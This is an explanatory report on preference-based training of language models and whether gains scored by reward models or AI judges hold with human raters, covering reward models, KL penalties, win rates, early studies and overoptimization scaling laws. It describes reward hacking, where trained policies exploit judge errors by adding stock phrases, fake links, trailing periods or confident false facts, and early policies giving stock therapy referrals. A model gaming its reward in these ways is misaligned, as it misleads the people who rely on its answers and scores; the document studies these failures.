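# Scaling online reinforcement learning on preference data, and whether gains scored by AI judges hold with people

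## How models are trained on preferences and how gains are measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between answers. A rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect many of these choices, train a second model to predict them, and then adjust the language model until the second model scores its answers highly. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) notes that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all went through some form of this training.

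Human raters are slow and expensive, so models now do much of the work of labeling training data, scoring answers during training and grading the finished model. A developer can train a chatbot and report that it beats its predecessor 70% of the time without ever showing an answer to a person. Whether people would agree with that figure varies from case to case, so it has to be tested.

### From two answers to a trained policy

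Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a large corpus, then fine-tune it on written examples of good answers, after which it can hold a conversation. Preference training comes next. It treats the model as a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt.

A *preference pair* consists of a prompt, two answers and a rater's label showing which answer they prefer. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests a polite apology, a short explanation and a new date. The other tells the student to say they are busy and let the professor deal with it. The rater picks the polite answer.

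Developers ask people to compare answers because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to give one an absolute score. But a label shows only that the chosen answer is better than the other, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, and both answers may be wrong.

To get from labels to scores, developers fit a *reward model*. This is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects two such numbers to a choice. If answer A has reward r(A) and answer B has reward r(B), and d is the difference r(A) − r(B), then

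P(rater chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring answer's chance rises to 73% if it leads by one point and 88% if it leads by two. Only differences matter, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to assign high probability to the choices raters made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen answer one point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scored it one point lower. After training on tens of thousands of pairs, the model's scores roughly reflect the raters' preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts, made by a team of about 40 contractors, for InstructGPT,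 the forerunner of ChatGPT.

The formula assumes that a single scale can represent everyone's preferences, which isn't always true. Zeng and colleagues construct a case with three raters, each perfectly consistent. One ranks three answers C, A, B; another ranks them B, C, A; the last ranks them A, B, C. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no set of scores can reproduce all three majority preferences.

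With a reward model in hand, developers no longer need a label for each answer. The policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. What it maximizes is

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

The second term is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. For a single answer, it compares how likely each of the two is to write that answer. Suppose the starting model would write an email once in 1,000 attempts and the trained policy writes it once in 10. The natural logarithm of that hundredfold increase is 4.6, so with β set at 0.1 the penalty lowers the email's reward by 0.46 points. According to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the penalty keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate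 and stops it from collapsing onto one high-scoring reply.

The policy that maximizes this objective gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If β is 1, an answer that scores one point higher than another becomes 2.7 times more likely relative to it than before training. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. A small difference in score can therefore dominate the policy's behaviour when the penalty is weak, even if the score is wrong.

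Two variants of the procedure recur in the literature. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes, samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each one by how far its score is above or below the group's average.

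### Offline, periodic and online training

In the pipeline described so far, raters finish labeling before the policy starts to change. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) calls this *offline* training and describes two alternatives. In *periodic* training, raters label answers from the current policy in stages. After each stage, developers train a new reward model and a new policy on all the labels so far, and the new policy writes the answers for the next stage. Each stage in the paper's Google DeepMind experiment had 400 batches of 64 comparisons, or 25,600 labels. In *online* training, developers update the reward model and the policy slightly after every batch of 64 comparisons, and the updated policy writes the answers for the next batch.

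Other papers use "online" more loosely. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe "iterated online" training at Anthropic, in which they gave crowdworkers new models roughly once a week for about five weeks. This is closer to periodic training under the DeepMind definitions.

A more serious confusion is over whether "online" training requires new preference labels or only new answers. Many researchers call training online if the policy writes new answers as it changes, even if a fixed reward model scores them. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) use the word this way in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, and state that their reward signal comes from the same stored comparisons that their offline method uses. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online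 Sampling* (2025) likewise counts a method as online when an external reward model supplies the preferences. Such a run collects no new information about what people prefer. In the other sense, online training also collects new labels for the new answers. *PILAF* (2025) describes the extreme version, which collects new answers and labels at every training step, as the most annotation-intensive setting.

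Training on fresh answers helps by itself. Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training on four public datasets and found that the online policies generally performed better at the same KL divergence and reached higher peak performance. They measured this with a *gold judge*, a model whose preferences are treated as ground truth in an experiment, so the finding shows agreement with another model rather than with people. But a reward model trained on older answers still has to score the new ones, and its training comparisons become less informative as the policy moves further from the one that produced those older answers.

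*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) shows that updating the grader during training can help considerably. Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories, with the much stronger Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for a human expert. They compared each method with the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores. Training against a fixed grader, a copy of Qwen3-8B with a grading prompt, achieved 8% of that improvement before the expert's scores began to fall. Fine-tuning the grader at intervals on fresh critiques from the expert raised this to about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer expert samples than direct training needed. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of fresh feedback, since the fixed grader had never learned from the expert at all. The results also depended on how the grader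 was updated. Rewriting its instructions after each round, without retraining it, achieved at most 35% of the improvement, with little gain after the first rewrite.

### Four kinds of measurement

The score from the reward model used in training is the easiest measure of progress to obtain, but also the weakest. The algorithm is designed to raise that score, so an increase mainly shows that the algorithm works.

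Scores from a judge that was not used in training are better evidence. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, then trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. More often the judge is an *LLM judge*, a general language model instructed to grade one answer or choose between two. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4 agreed with human choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other, though LLM judges have biases, for instance towards longer answers. A separate judge may be only partly independent. Bai's two reward models learned from different comparisons, but those came from the same pool of crowdworkers, so the models could make the same mistakes.

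People can also be used to measure gains. Raters or volunteers can compare answers from the old and new models, or a company can track what users do, such as whether they click thumbs up, how long they stay and whether they come back the next day. The usual way to study behaviour is an *A/B test*, which randomly gives users the old or the new model and compares what they do. The two methods can give different results, because a person may return every day to a chatbot whose individual answers they would rate as mediocre.

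Most of these results are reported as a *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a model's answer beats a named baseline's answer. If raters choose the new model's answer on 620 of 1,000 prompts, its win rate is 62%, and 50% would mean no difference. Asghari and colleagues use a reward model to get a finer measure. They average the Bradley–Terry probabilities for 1,000 test prompts, so a narrow win counts for less than a wide one. Neither number can be interpreted without knowing the baseline, because a 90% win rate against a weak model may be less impressive than 55% against a strong one.

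Win rates, reward differences and Elo ratings (the chess scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one) are different ways of writing the same quantity. Bai and colleagues give the conversion, about 174 Elo points for each point of reward:

| Reward difference | Elo points | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 35 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 87 | 62% |
| 1 | 174 | 73% |
| 2 | 347 | 88% |
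| 3 | 521 | 95% |

The rows in the table match exactly only if the reward lead is the same on every prompt, which it never is. The table still shows that win rates flatten near the top because going from 88% to 95% takes as much extra reward as going from 73% to 88%.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, applies the same mathematics to votes from the public. A visitor to the website types any prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one, or presses "tie" or "both are bad", and only then sees which models they were. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. Its operators fit one Bradley–Terry score per model, choosing the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. This lets them compare models that have rarely been paired. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C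 60% of the time, the fitted scores imply that A would beat C about 69% of the time.

Arena shows closely matched pairs of models more often because they are the hardest to separate, then reweights the votes to correct for this imbalance when fitting the scores. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so models whose intervals overlap can share a rank. Arena used Elo ratings at first, but Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley–Terry scores because these are better suited to statistical estimation. The scores summarize the choices of people who visit a free chatbot-testing site, and 77% of the conversations were in English.

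### What it means for a gain to transfer

A gain from training on preference data *transfers* if people prefer the new policy to the baseline by a margin similar to the one scored by a reward model or an LLM judge. If the new policy's win rate is 75% with the judge but 56% with people, the gain has transferred in direction but mostly not in size. If its win rate with people is 45%, they prefer the baseline despite the gain scored by the judge.

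Bai and colleagues found that their reward model's probabilities matched crowdworkers' choices well, so they argued that people should prefer a policy with a given reward at a predictable rate. They limited this claim to scores within the range they had checked and to users who resemble the crowdworkers, but the match in probabilities or either condition can fail.

An AI judge may misjudge ordinary answers, even from chatbots that were not trained against it. Suppose two such chatbots are asked when a bridge opened. One gives the year, and the other adds three paragraphs on the bridge's history. The judge might pick the longer answer 70% of the time, while people, who wanted only the year, pick it 40% of the time. Training doesn't cause this error, so a developer can catch it beforehand by comparing the judge's choices with human votes on a sample of everyday answers.

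A judge can pass that check and the gain can still fail to hold with people, because training pulls the policy towards the judge's errors. In the example of the student's email, the reward model might be accurate except that it mistakenly adds a point to any email containing the words "I take full responsibility". The starting policy uses the phrase in one email out of 200, so it appears about five times in a test on 1,000 emails, too rarely to lower the judge's measured accuracy much. With β at 0.1, training on that one-point lead multiplies the odds of the phrase by about 22,000, and it then appears in 99 emails out of 100. By the reward model's scores, the trained policy wins 73% of comparisons with the starting policy. People see the same emails with a pompous sentence added, and perhaps 45% of them prefer the new version. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, or *overoptimization*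 when the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

Even when the judge makes no mistakes, a gain may not hold with users, because they can differ from the people whose preferences the judge learned. For example, a reward model might learn from forty retired teachers and predict their choices perfectly. The teachers like full sentences and a formal close, and they prefer the trained policy to the old model 80% of the time. But the policy's users are shift workers writing to a supervisor from a phone, who want two lines and prefer the old model. Collecting more votes from the teachers would confirm the gain without revealing that the users disagree.

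Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method aligns a model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers. When Bai and colleagues had Anthropic's researchers label some of the pairs that crowdworkers had labeled, the two groups agreed on only about 63%, so a judge that copied the crowdworkers perfectly would have contradicted the researchers on more than a third of the pairs. Over thousands of prompts, such disagreements may cancel out and leave the win rate unchanged, but this is less likely after weeks of training the policy toward one group's preferences.

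## Early systems whose gains were checked by human raters

Three studies published between 2020 and 2023 had people judge their trained models' answers. OpenAI ran the first, on summaries of Reddit posts. Anthropic trained a general chatbot, and Google DeepMind then reused both companies' data to test whether an AI labeler could replace human labelers. People preferred the trained models in all three studies, but the OpenAI and Anthropic studies also show human preference falling short of the reward model's predictions.

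### Summaries that people preferred

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (word fragments), or about 35 words. After filtering, they had 123,169 posts, more than half of them from a forum about relationships. One baseline was the short summary, marked "TL;DR", that each poster had written at the end of the post. The other was a supervised model trained to imitate those summaries, with no preference training.

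The preference data consisted of 64,832 comparisons. According to OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, a web page about the project, about 80 contractors labeled the data for an hourly wage. Of the 21 who answered a survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. Before reading a post, the labelers wrote down how they understood each summary, which exposed ambiguities they would have missed afterwards. The researchers labeled some pairs themselves, discussed disagreements with the contractors and dismissed the weakest performers. On one subset, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The researchers took these steps because labelers in an earlier OpenAI project had given high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were mediocre.

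By DeepMind's definitions, Stiennon and colleagues' method was closer to periodic training than to offline training, though they called it offline. They collected a large batch of labels, retrained the reward model on all the labels so far, and included summaries from newer policies in later batches. The final policies, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, each wrote a million summaries during training. The larger one ended at a KL divergence of 14 from the supervised model. Averaged over 48 tokens, this means the policy made each token it wrote about 1.3 times as likely as the supervised model did, so it had not moved far.

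Labelers preferred the larger policy's summaries to the ones Reddit posters wrote 70% of the time. The smaller policy won 61% of its comparisons with the posters' summaries, while a supervised model ten times its size won 43%. On a seven-point scale, labelers gave the top score to 45% of the larger policy's summaries, 23% of the posters' and 20% of the supervised model's.

Part of this gain came from length, because labelers tended to prefer longer summaries and the policies learned to write close to the limit. OpenAI estimates that the larger policy would have won 65% of comparisons at equal length, so most of its lead over the Reddit authors remained. The policies also summarized news articles well, although their preference data and reinforcement learning used only Reddit posts. Labelers rated the larger policy's news summaries almost as highly as the much longer summaries from a same-sized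 model fine-tuned on news.

Between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy at predicting labelers' choices by about 1.1 percentage points. Doubling the model's size added about 1.8 points.

### Training past the peak

To see how far this kind of training could go, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an earlier version of the reward model with a range of KL penalties. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the Reddit authors'. With light training, people liked the summaries more as the reward rose. OpenAI reports that this preference peaked when the predicted reward reached roughly the 99th percentile of rewards for the Reddit authors' summaries.

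Beyond that point, human preference fell increasingly far below the reward model's prediction. Eventually the model's scores were anti-correlated with people's choices, so people tended to like higher-scoring summaries less.

Stiennon and colleagues published samples from a policy that had reached a KL divergence of 250. Over 48 tokens, that means each token was on average about 180 times as likely as before. The policy's summary of a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". In its summary of a post about a broken fridge, the landlord also "stubbornly postponees" the repair. Most of the samples end by begging for help or change, in nearly the same words. A flaw in the final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model may help explain these endings. The researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries that posters had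 written on a forum for embarrassing stories, where they aren't seeking advice, and the reward model scored the altered version higher about two-thirds of the time.

KL divergence is only a rough guide to how hard a policy has been trained. The researchers also sampled many summaries from the supervised model and kept the one with the highest reward. People liked these about as much as summaries from a reinforcement-learning policy with the same average reward, although that policy had a higher KL divergence from the supervised model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) later fitted curves to the rise and fall in quality, using a model in place of human labelers.

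Anthropic looked for the same divergence in a much larger model, with 52 billion parameters. Asking people to rate every stage of training is slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues first used the pair of reward models described earlier, each fitted to half of about 140,000 comparisons. The two gave similar scores early in training, but after about 150,000 training samples, the reward model used in training scored the policy higher than the other one did. Larger reward models were more reliable. When the researchers trained policies against small reward models, the 52-billion-parameter reward model eventually gave those policies poor scores.

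The test can't detect errors that both reward models share. For example, Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work, so a reward model trained on either half of the data could learn to reward fake links.

Bai and colleagues therefore also asked crowdworkers to compare versions of the policy saved at different points in training. The policy's Elo scores, based on the crowdworkers' votes, rose substantially but less than the reward model had predicted. The researchers attributed much of the gap to the policy's answers drifting away from those the reward model was trained on.

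The KL penalty did little to prevent this. Anthropic set the penalty's coefficient, β, at 0.001, and the KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary. For much of training, the gain in reward grew in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain required four times the divergence from the starting policy.

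Some of Anthropic's early policies recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure at all. Bai and colleagues traced this to their data on harmful requests, which crowdworkers had produced by trying to provoke the model and picking the *more harmful* of two answers. These comparisons taught the reward model what to avoid but included few thoughtful replies, so a stock response could earn a very high score.

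### Retraining on fresh comparisons

Reward models become unreliable at high scores partly because their training data contains few answers that good. To collect more, about once a week Anthropic's researchers had crowdworkers compare answers from their best policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies on the mixture. They used several versions of the policy at once because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied.

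The crowdworkers were US-based Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and Upwork freelancers. Early in the project, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic selected workers for the quality of their writing and didn't screen them for agreement with its researchers. The workers held open-ended conversations and chose between two replies at each turn. The helpfulness data included 44,000 comparisons from the starting model and 22,000 from the weekly policies. Another 52,000 came from a system that wrote several answers, most often 16, and showed the one its reward model scored highest.

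Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on all of this to one trained without the weekly data, but the online policy also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment. Using otherwise identical settings, they trained one policy on the 44,000 comparisons from the starting model and another on a mixture of the same size, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

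The controlled experiment is good evidence that comparisons between better answers are more useful than the same number of comparisons between worse ones. It is weaker evidence for weekly retraining, since only a third of the mixture came from the weekly policies. The raters also came from the same workforce that supplied the labels, so any tastes they shared would have helped the winning policy.

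Anthropic also hired professional writers to write replies as the assistant, and crowdworkers preferred the online model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warned against treating this result as a measure of performance on real tasks.

### AI labels in place of human ones

In the first two studies, people supplied both the training labels and the final ratings. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used a language model to label the training data and kept human raters for the final test. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The labeler was PaLM 2 L, a large Google model with no special training for the task, and the policy was PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller model from the same family.

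For each pair of answers, the researchers measured the probability PaLM 2 L assigned to "1" and "2" as its verdict. For summaries and helpful dialogue, they first prompted it to explain which answer was better. They repeated this with the answers in reverse order and averaged the results, because position affected the verdict. PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times in 18% of summary pairs, and PaLM 2 XS did so in 56%. The researchers then trained a reward model on the AI labels and used it to train a policy. For comparison, they trained another policy on the original human labels, which came from OpenAI's summary data (92,000 comparisons) and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (over 40,000 each). They estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents and a human one 67 cents.

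Human evaluators ranked answers from the different policies without knowing ties as an option. There were about 2,000 sets of answers across the study, with three raters for each. The paper doesn't describe who the raters were. Its win rates for summaries and helpful dialogue, with an estimate of what they would have been for answers of equal length, are as follows:

| Task | Comparison | Human win rate | At equal length |
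|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | AI labels v. supervised model | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries | Human labels v. supervised model | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries | AI labels v. human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue | AI labels v. supervised model | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue | Human labels v. supervised model | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue | AI labels v. human labels | 52% | 50% |

For harmless dialogue, raters judged each answer separately. They rated 88% of the answers from the policy trained on AI labels as harmless, compared with 76% from the policy trained on human labels and 64% from the supervised model.

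AI labels worked about as well as human labels on two tasks and better on the third. But on summaries, length accounts for more than half of the lead over the supervised model, a larger share than in OpenAI's study. Lee and colleagues also tested the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, where neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement after they corrected for length. Human raters can share an AI judge's bias toward longer answers, so a gain can hold with them even if the answers aren't much better.

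The AI labels did well even though the reward model trained on them was less accurate by the usual measure. On held-out pairs of summaries, it matched people's choices 74.2% of the time, against 79.3% for the reward model trained on human labels. In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues had the AI label the summaries twice, once with a short prompt and once with a prompt that gave detailed instructions and asked for reasons. The reward model trained on the short-prompt labels was more accurate on held-out pairs, at 77.9% against 74.2%, yet raters preferred the policy trained with the detailed prompt 59% of the time. A comparison of only two policies is just a hint of a general pattern, but it means that a developer can't safely choose a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs alone.

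Training ran for eight passes through the prompts, with a weight of 0.05 on the KL penalty and 0.95 on the reward. To choose which version of each policy the human raters would evaluate, the researchers took four with high rewards, had an LLM judge compare them with the supervised model, and read about a dozen examples themselves. Before showing the summaries to raters, they also deleted stray periods and spaces that the policies had learned to add at the end, possibly a form of reward hacking. Lee and colleagues did not publish the LLM judge's win rates alongside the human ones, so the study shows that training on AI labels can produce summaries that people prefer, but not whether the judge preferred them by the same margin.

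### How far the results reach

These experiments are strong evidence that training against a reward model improves more than the model's scores. In the Google DeepMind study, the human-label summarization policy learned from the choices of OpenAI's contractors and won 73% of comparisons judged by Google's raters, who were almost certainly different people. At least some of what the reward model had learned was therefore not specific to the original labelers.

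The conditions were favourable, however. The policies started from models that made many obvious mistakes, which left plenty of room for improvements that both a reward model and a person could detect. Most answers were short enough to read in a minute. Researchers chose moderate training settings or inspected several versions before picking one. Systems from 2025 and 2026 start from a much higher level, and some go through many more rounds of training. Meta's social chatbots, for example, went through fifteen versions. OpenAI's experiment showed that a policy can improve in people's judgment under light training and get worse under heavier training against the same reward model.

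Better answers are also harder to compare. Anthropic's final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices with 74% accuracy on answers from the starting model, but only 67% on answers from the weekly policies. In OpenAI's study, labelers agreed with each other on about 71% of pairs from the larger supervised model and about 60% of pairs from the policy trained on their preferences, though the second figure has a standard error of six points. When answers differ little in quality, a judge's modest preference for length or confidence can decide more of the comparisons.

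A stronger model can also exploit a judge's errors in ways that are harder to notice. OpenAI's overtrained policy wrote gibberish that any reader would reject. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on a more plausible failure, a fluent, detailed answer about US presidential elections that Anthropic's researchers had written by hand. It gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win; the total is 538. The reward models scored it far above an honest "I don't know". A more capable policy could learn to produce such answers by itself, and raters who didn't check the facts might prefer them too.

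## Scaling laws measured with a stand-in for human judgment

Finding a rule that predicts where quality peaks takes far more measurements than OpenAI and Anthropic could afford to collect from people. Researchers therefore replace human raters with a gold judge, usually a large reward model.

The gold judge scores pairs of answers and labels the higher-scoring one as preferred. A smaller reward model learns from these labels. Researchers then train a policy against the smaller model, or use it to select answers, and have both models score the result. The smaller model's score is the proxy reward, and the gold judge's score is treated as true quality, so measuring the gap between them requires only running a model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains why the gold judge is usually much larger than the reward models that learn from it. Human preferences are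 too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully, and a small model that copies a large one falls short in a similar way.

### The curves from 2022

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold judge was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest.

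The researchers optimized against each reward model with reinforcement learning and with *best-of-N* selection, which OpenAI had already tried on summaries. Best-of-N takes N answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The chosen answers still differ from what the policy usually writes, by a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N (using the natural logarithm), which is 1.4 for the best of 10 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

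One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model picked "A sponge" from 10 answers, but a description of a tornado from 100. The proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

Single prompts like this one are erratic, but the average over many prompts followed smooth curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score over the starting policy was

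best-of-N: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Gao and his co-authors fitted α and β to their data. α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimization lowers it. With best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it predicted the new results well when they then extended the experiment to N = 60,000.

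Reinforcement learning needed a larger KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same quality, as in OpenAI's work on summaries. It also needed a larger divergence to overoptimize. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Optimizing against a larger reward model raised the gold score more. In the reinforcement-learning formula, α was nearly the same for all reward model sizes, while β fell smoothly as size increased. With best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly with size. The peak best-of-N gain is α²/4β, so halving β alone would double it. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, since it limited how far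 the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same 2,000 made no difference. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that α and β changed less cleanly with the amount of data than with reward-model size, and they gave no formula for the effect of data.

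They also suggested why quality first rises too slowly and then falls. Random noise in the reward model wastes part of the optimization. If the noise varies as much as the gold score does, each extra point of proxy reward brings only half a point of gold score. But such simple noise can't make quality fall. To explain the fall, they pointed mainly to the drift Bai and colleagues had described, towards answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length even after it stops helping.

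### How much a given number of comparisons can buy

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias studied how a policy's best achievable gain depends on M, the number of labeled comparisons available, and K, the *KL budget*, which is how far the policy may move from its starting point. They proved that this gain grows roughly as the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller.

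Their proof uses a simplified world with a huge pool of possible answers. Each answer's gold reward is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a fraction p of the pool relevant, so p describes how far labels collected for some prompts help with others. If p is 1, every labeled answer is a candidate for every prompt. The researchers choose which pairs to label in advance, without knowing anything about the rewards. In this world, no policy can beat

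gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The part of the proof that deals with K starts from a policy that has no information about rewards. Its gain is zero on average, and the rewards of its answers follow the bell curve. A standard inequality limits how much any average can change when the policy moves by a KL divergence of K. Applied to the gain multiplied by any positive number t, it gives

t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

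where the last term comes from the shape of the bell curve. Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. Since this is true for every t, the researchers can pick the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is √(2K)/σ. The result is gain ≤ σ√(2K). This is the same square-root growth that Bai and colleagues saw in their reward model's scores and Gao and colleagues saw in the gold score early in optimization.

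The rest of the proof doesn't depend on K. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the labels contain no information about any others, so choosing an unlabeled answer gains nothing on average. About 2pM of the labeled answers are relevant to a given prompt. Even if their rewards were known exactly, a policy could do no better than pick the best one, so the gain can't exceed the largest of 2pM draws from the bell curve.

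That height grows very slowly because extreme draws are rare. A draw more than 3σ above average occurs about once in 740 tries, and one more than 4σ above about once in 32,000. To get an exact limit, the proof replaces the maximum with a sum. The quantity e^(t × best gain) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × gain) over the relevant labeled answers, and the average of this total is at most (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives the same inequality as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the same choice of t completes the proof. Both arguments still hold when the labels are noisy.

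Suppose K is large enough not to matter, p is 1, and a developer goes from 20,000 comparisons to 200,000. The logarithm of M rises by 23%, from 9.9 to 12.2, so the rough limit, which grows with its square root, rises by 11%. With the exact expression, log(1 + 2M), the limit rises by 10.3%, from 4.60σ to 5.08σ. Doubling the rough limit would require 160 quadrillion comparisons, which is 20,000 to the fourth power.

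A cleverer algorithm cannot increase the gain much, because Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to the upper limit. With 20,000 comparisons, a developer can fully rank 200 answers by comparing every pair, which takes 19,900. The upper limit allows for 40,000 answers, and log 200 is half of log 40,000. For large M and K, the achievable gain is therefore at least 1/√2, or about 71%, of the upper limit.

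The formula also shows why K should grow with log M. If K is below log(pM), the labels could support a larger gain than the KL budget allows. If K is above it, the extra budget can't raise the limit on the gain. In best-of-N sampling, for example, a KL budget of log M allows choosing among about 2.7 times M answers, while M comparisons cover at most twice M. Searching through many more answers than the labels cover adds chances to find the reward model's errors but no information about quality. When p is 1, the budget that matches log(pM) is about 10 for 20,000 comparisons, and it rises by only 2.3 with each tenfold increase in data.

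The limit levels off once K passes log(pM) but never falls, so the theory itself doesn't predict overoptimization. The proof that the limit is nearly achievable assumes an ideal reward model, which scores each answer at exactly its expected gold reward given the labels. Optimizing harder against such a model would do no harm, but a real reward model has errors that the policy can exploit with unused budget.

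Developers can't apply these values of K directly to reinforcement learning, which uses far more KL divergence to reach the same gain. But the budget should still grow slowly as data accumulates.

### The test with a 70-billion-parameter judge

Aouad and colleagues then tested their formula on real language models. The gold judge was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a reward model from the chip company NVIDIA. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts that visitors had typed into Arena. The researchers grouped the answers into 300 pairs per prompt, and the gold judge labeled all 300,000 pairs. They then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

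For the final measurement, Qwen3-4B-Instruct generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The reward model chose the best of N answers for many values of N, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold score across those values. They also tried *policy tilting*, which reweights the answers to approximate the policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would ideally produce.

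They fitted four curves to the results from ten datasets of different sizes. Each number below is the share of the variation in peak gold reward that its curve explains.

| Reward model | Labels | Selection | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-N | 99.2% | 99.0% | 80.3% | 57.1% |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-N | 95.1% | 95.4% | 77.5% | 53.7% |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-N | 96.3% | 95.7% | 74.3% | 51.1% |
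| 4B | exact | tilting | 97.0% | 96.3% | 72.1% | 47.6% |

For all three reward models, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the gold judge's labels were exact. For the noisy runs, the researchers turned the gold judge's scores into probabilities and used them to draw each label at random, which reversed about a third of the labels. The square root of log M then explained about 95% or 96% of the variation.

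These results rule out linear growth in M or √M, but they are much weaker evidence for √(log M) over log M. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M goes from 6.4 to 12.6, and over this short range the two curves have nearly the same shape. With exact labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better for the two larger reward models but not for the smallest. Each curve also had a free starting level, which the theory doesn't have, so the experiment tests how growth slows but doesn't confirm the 11% in the example above.

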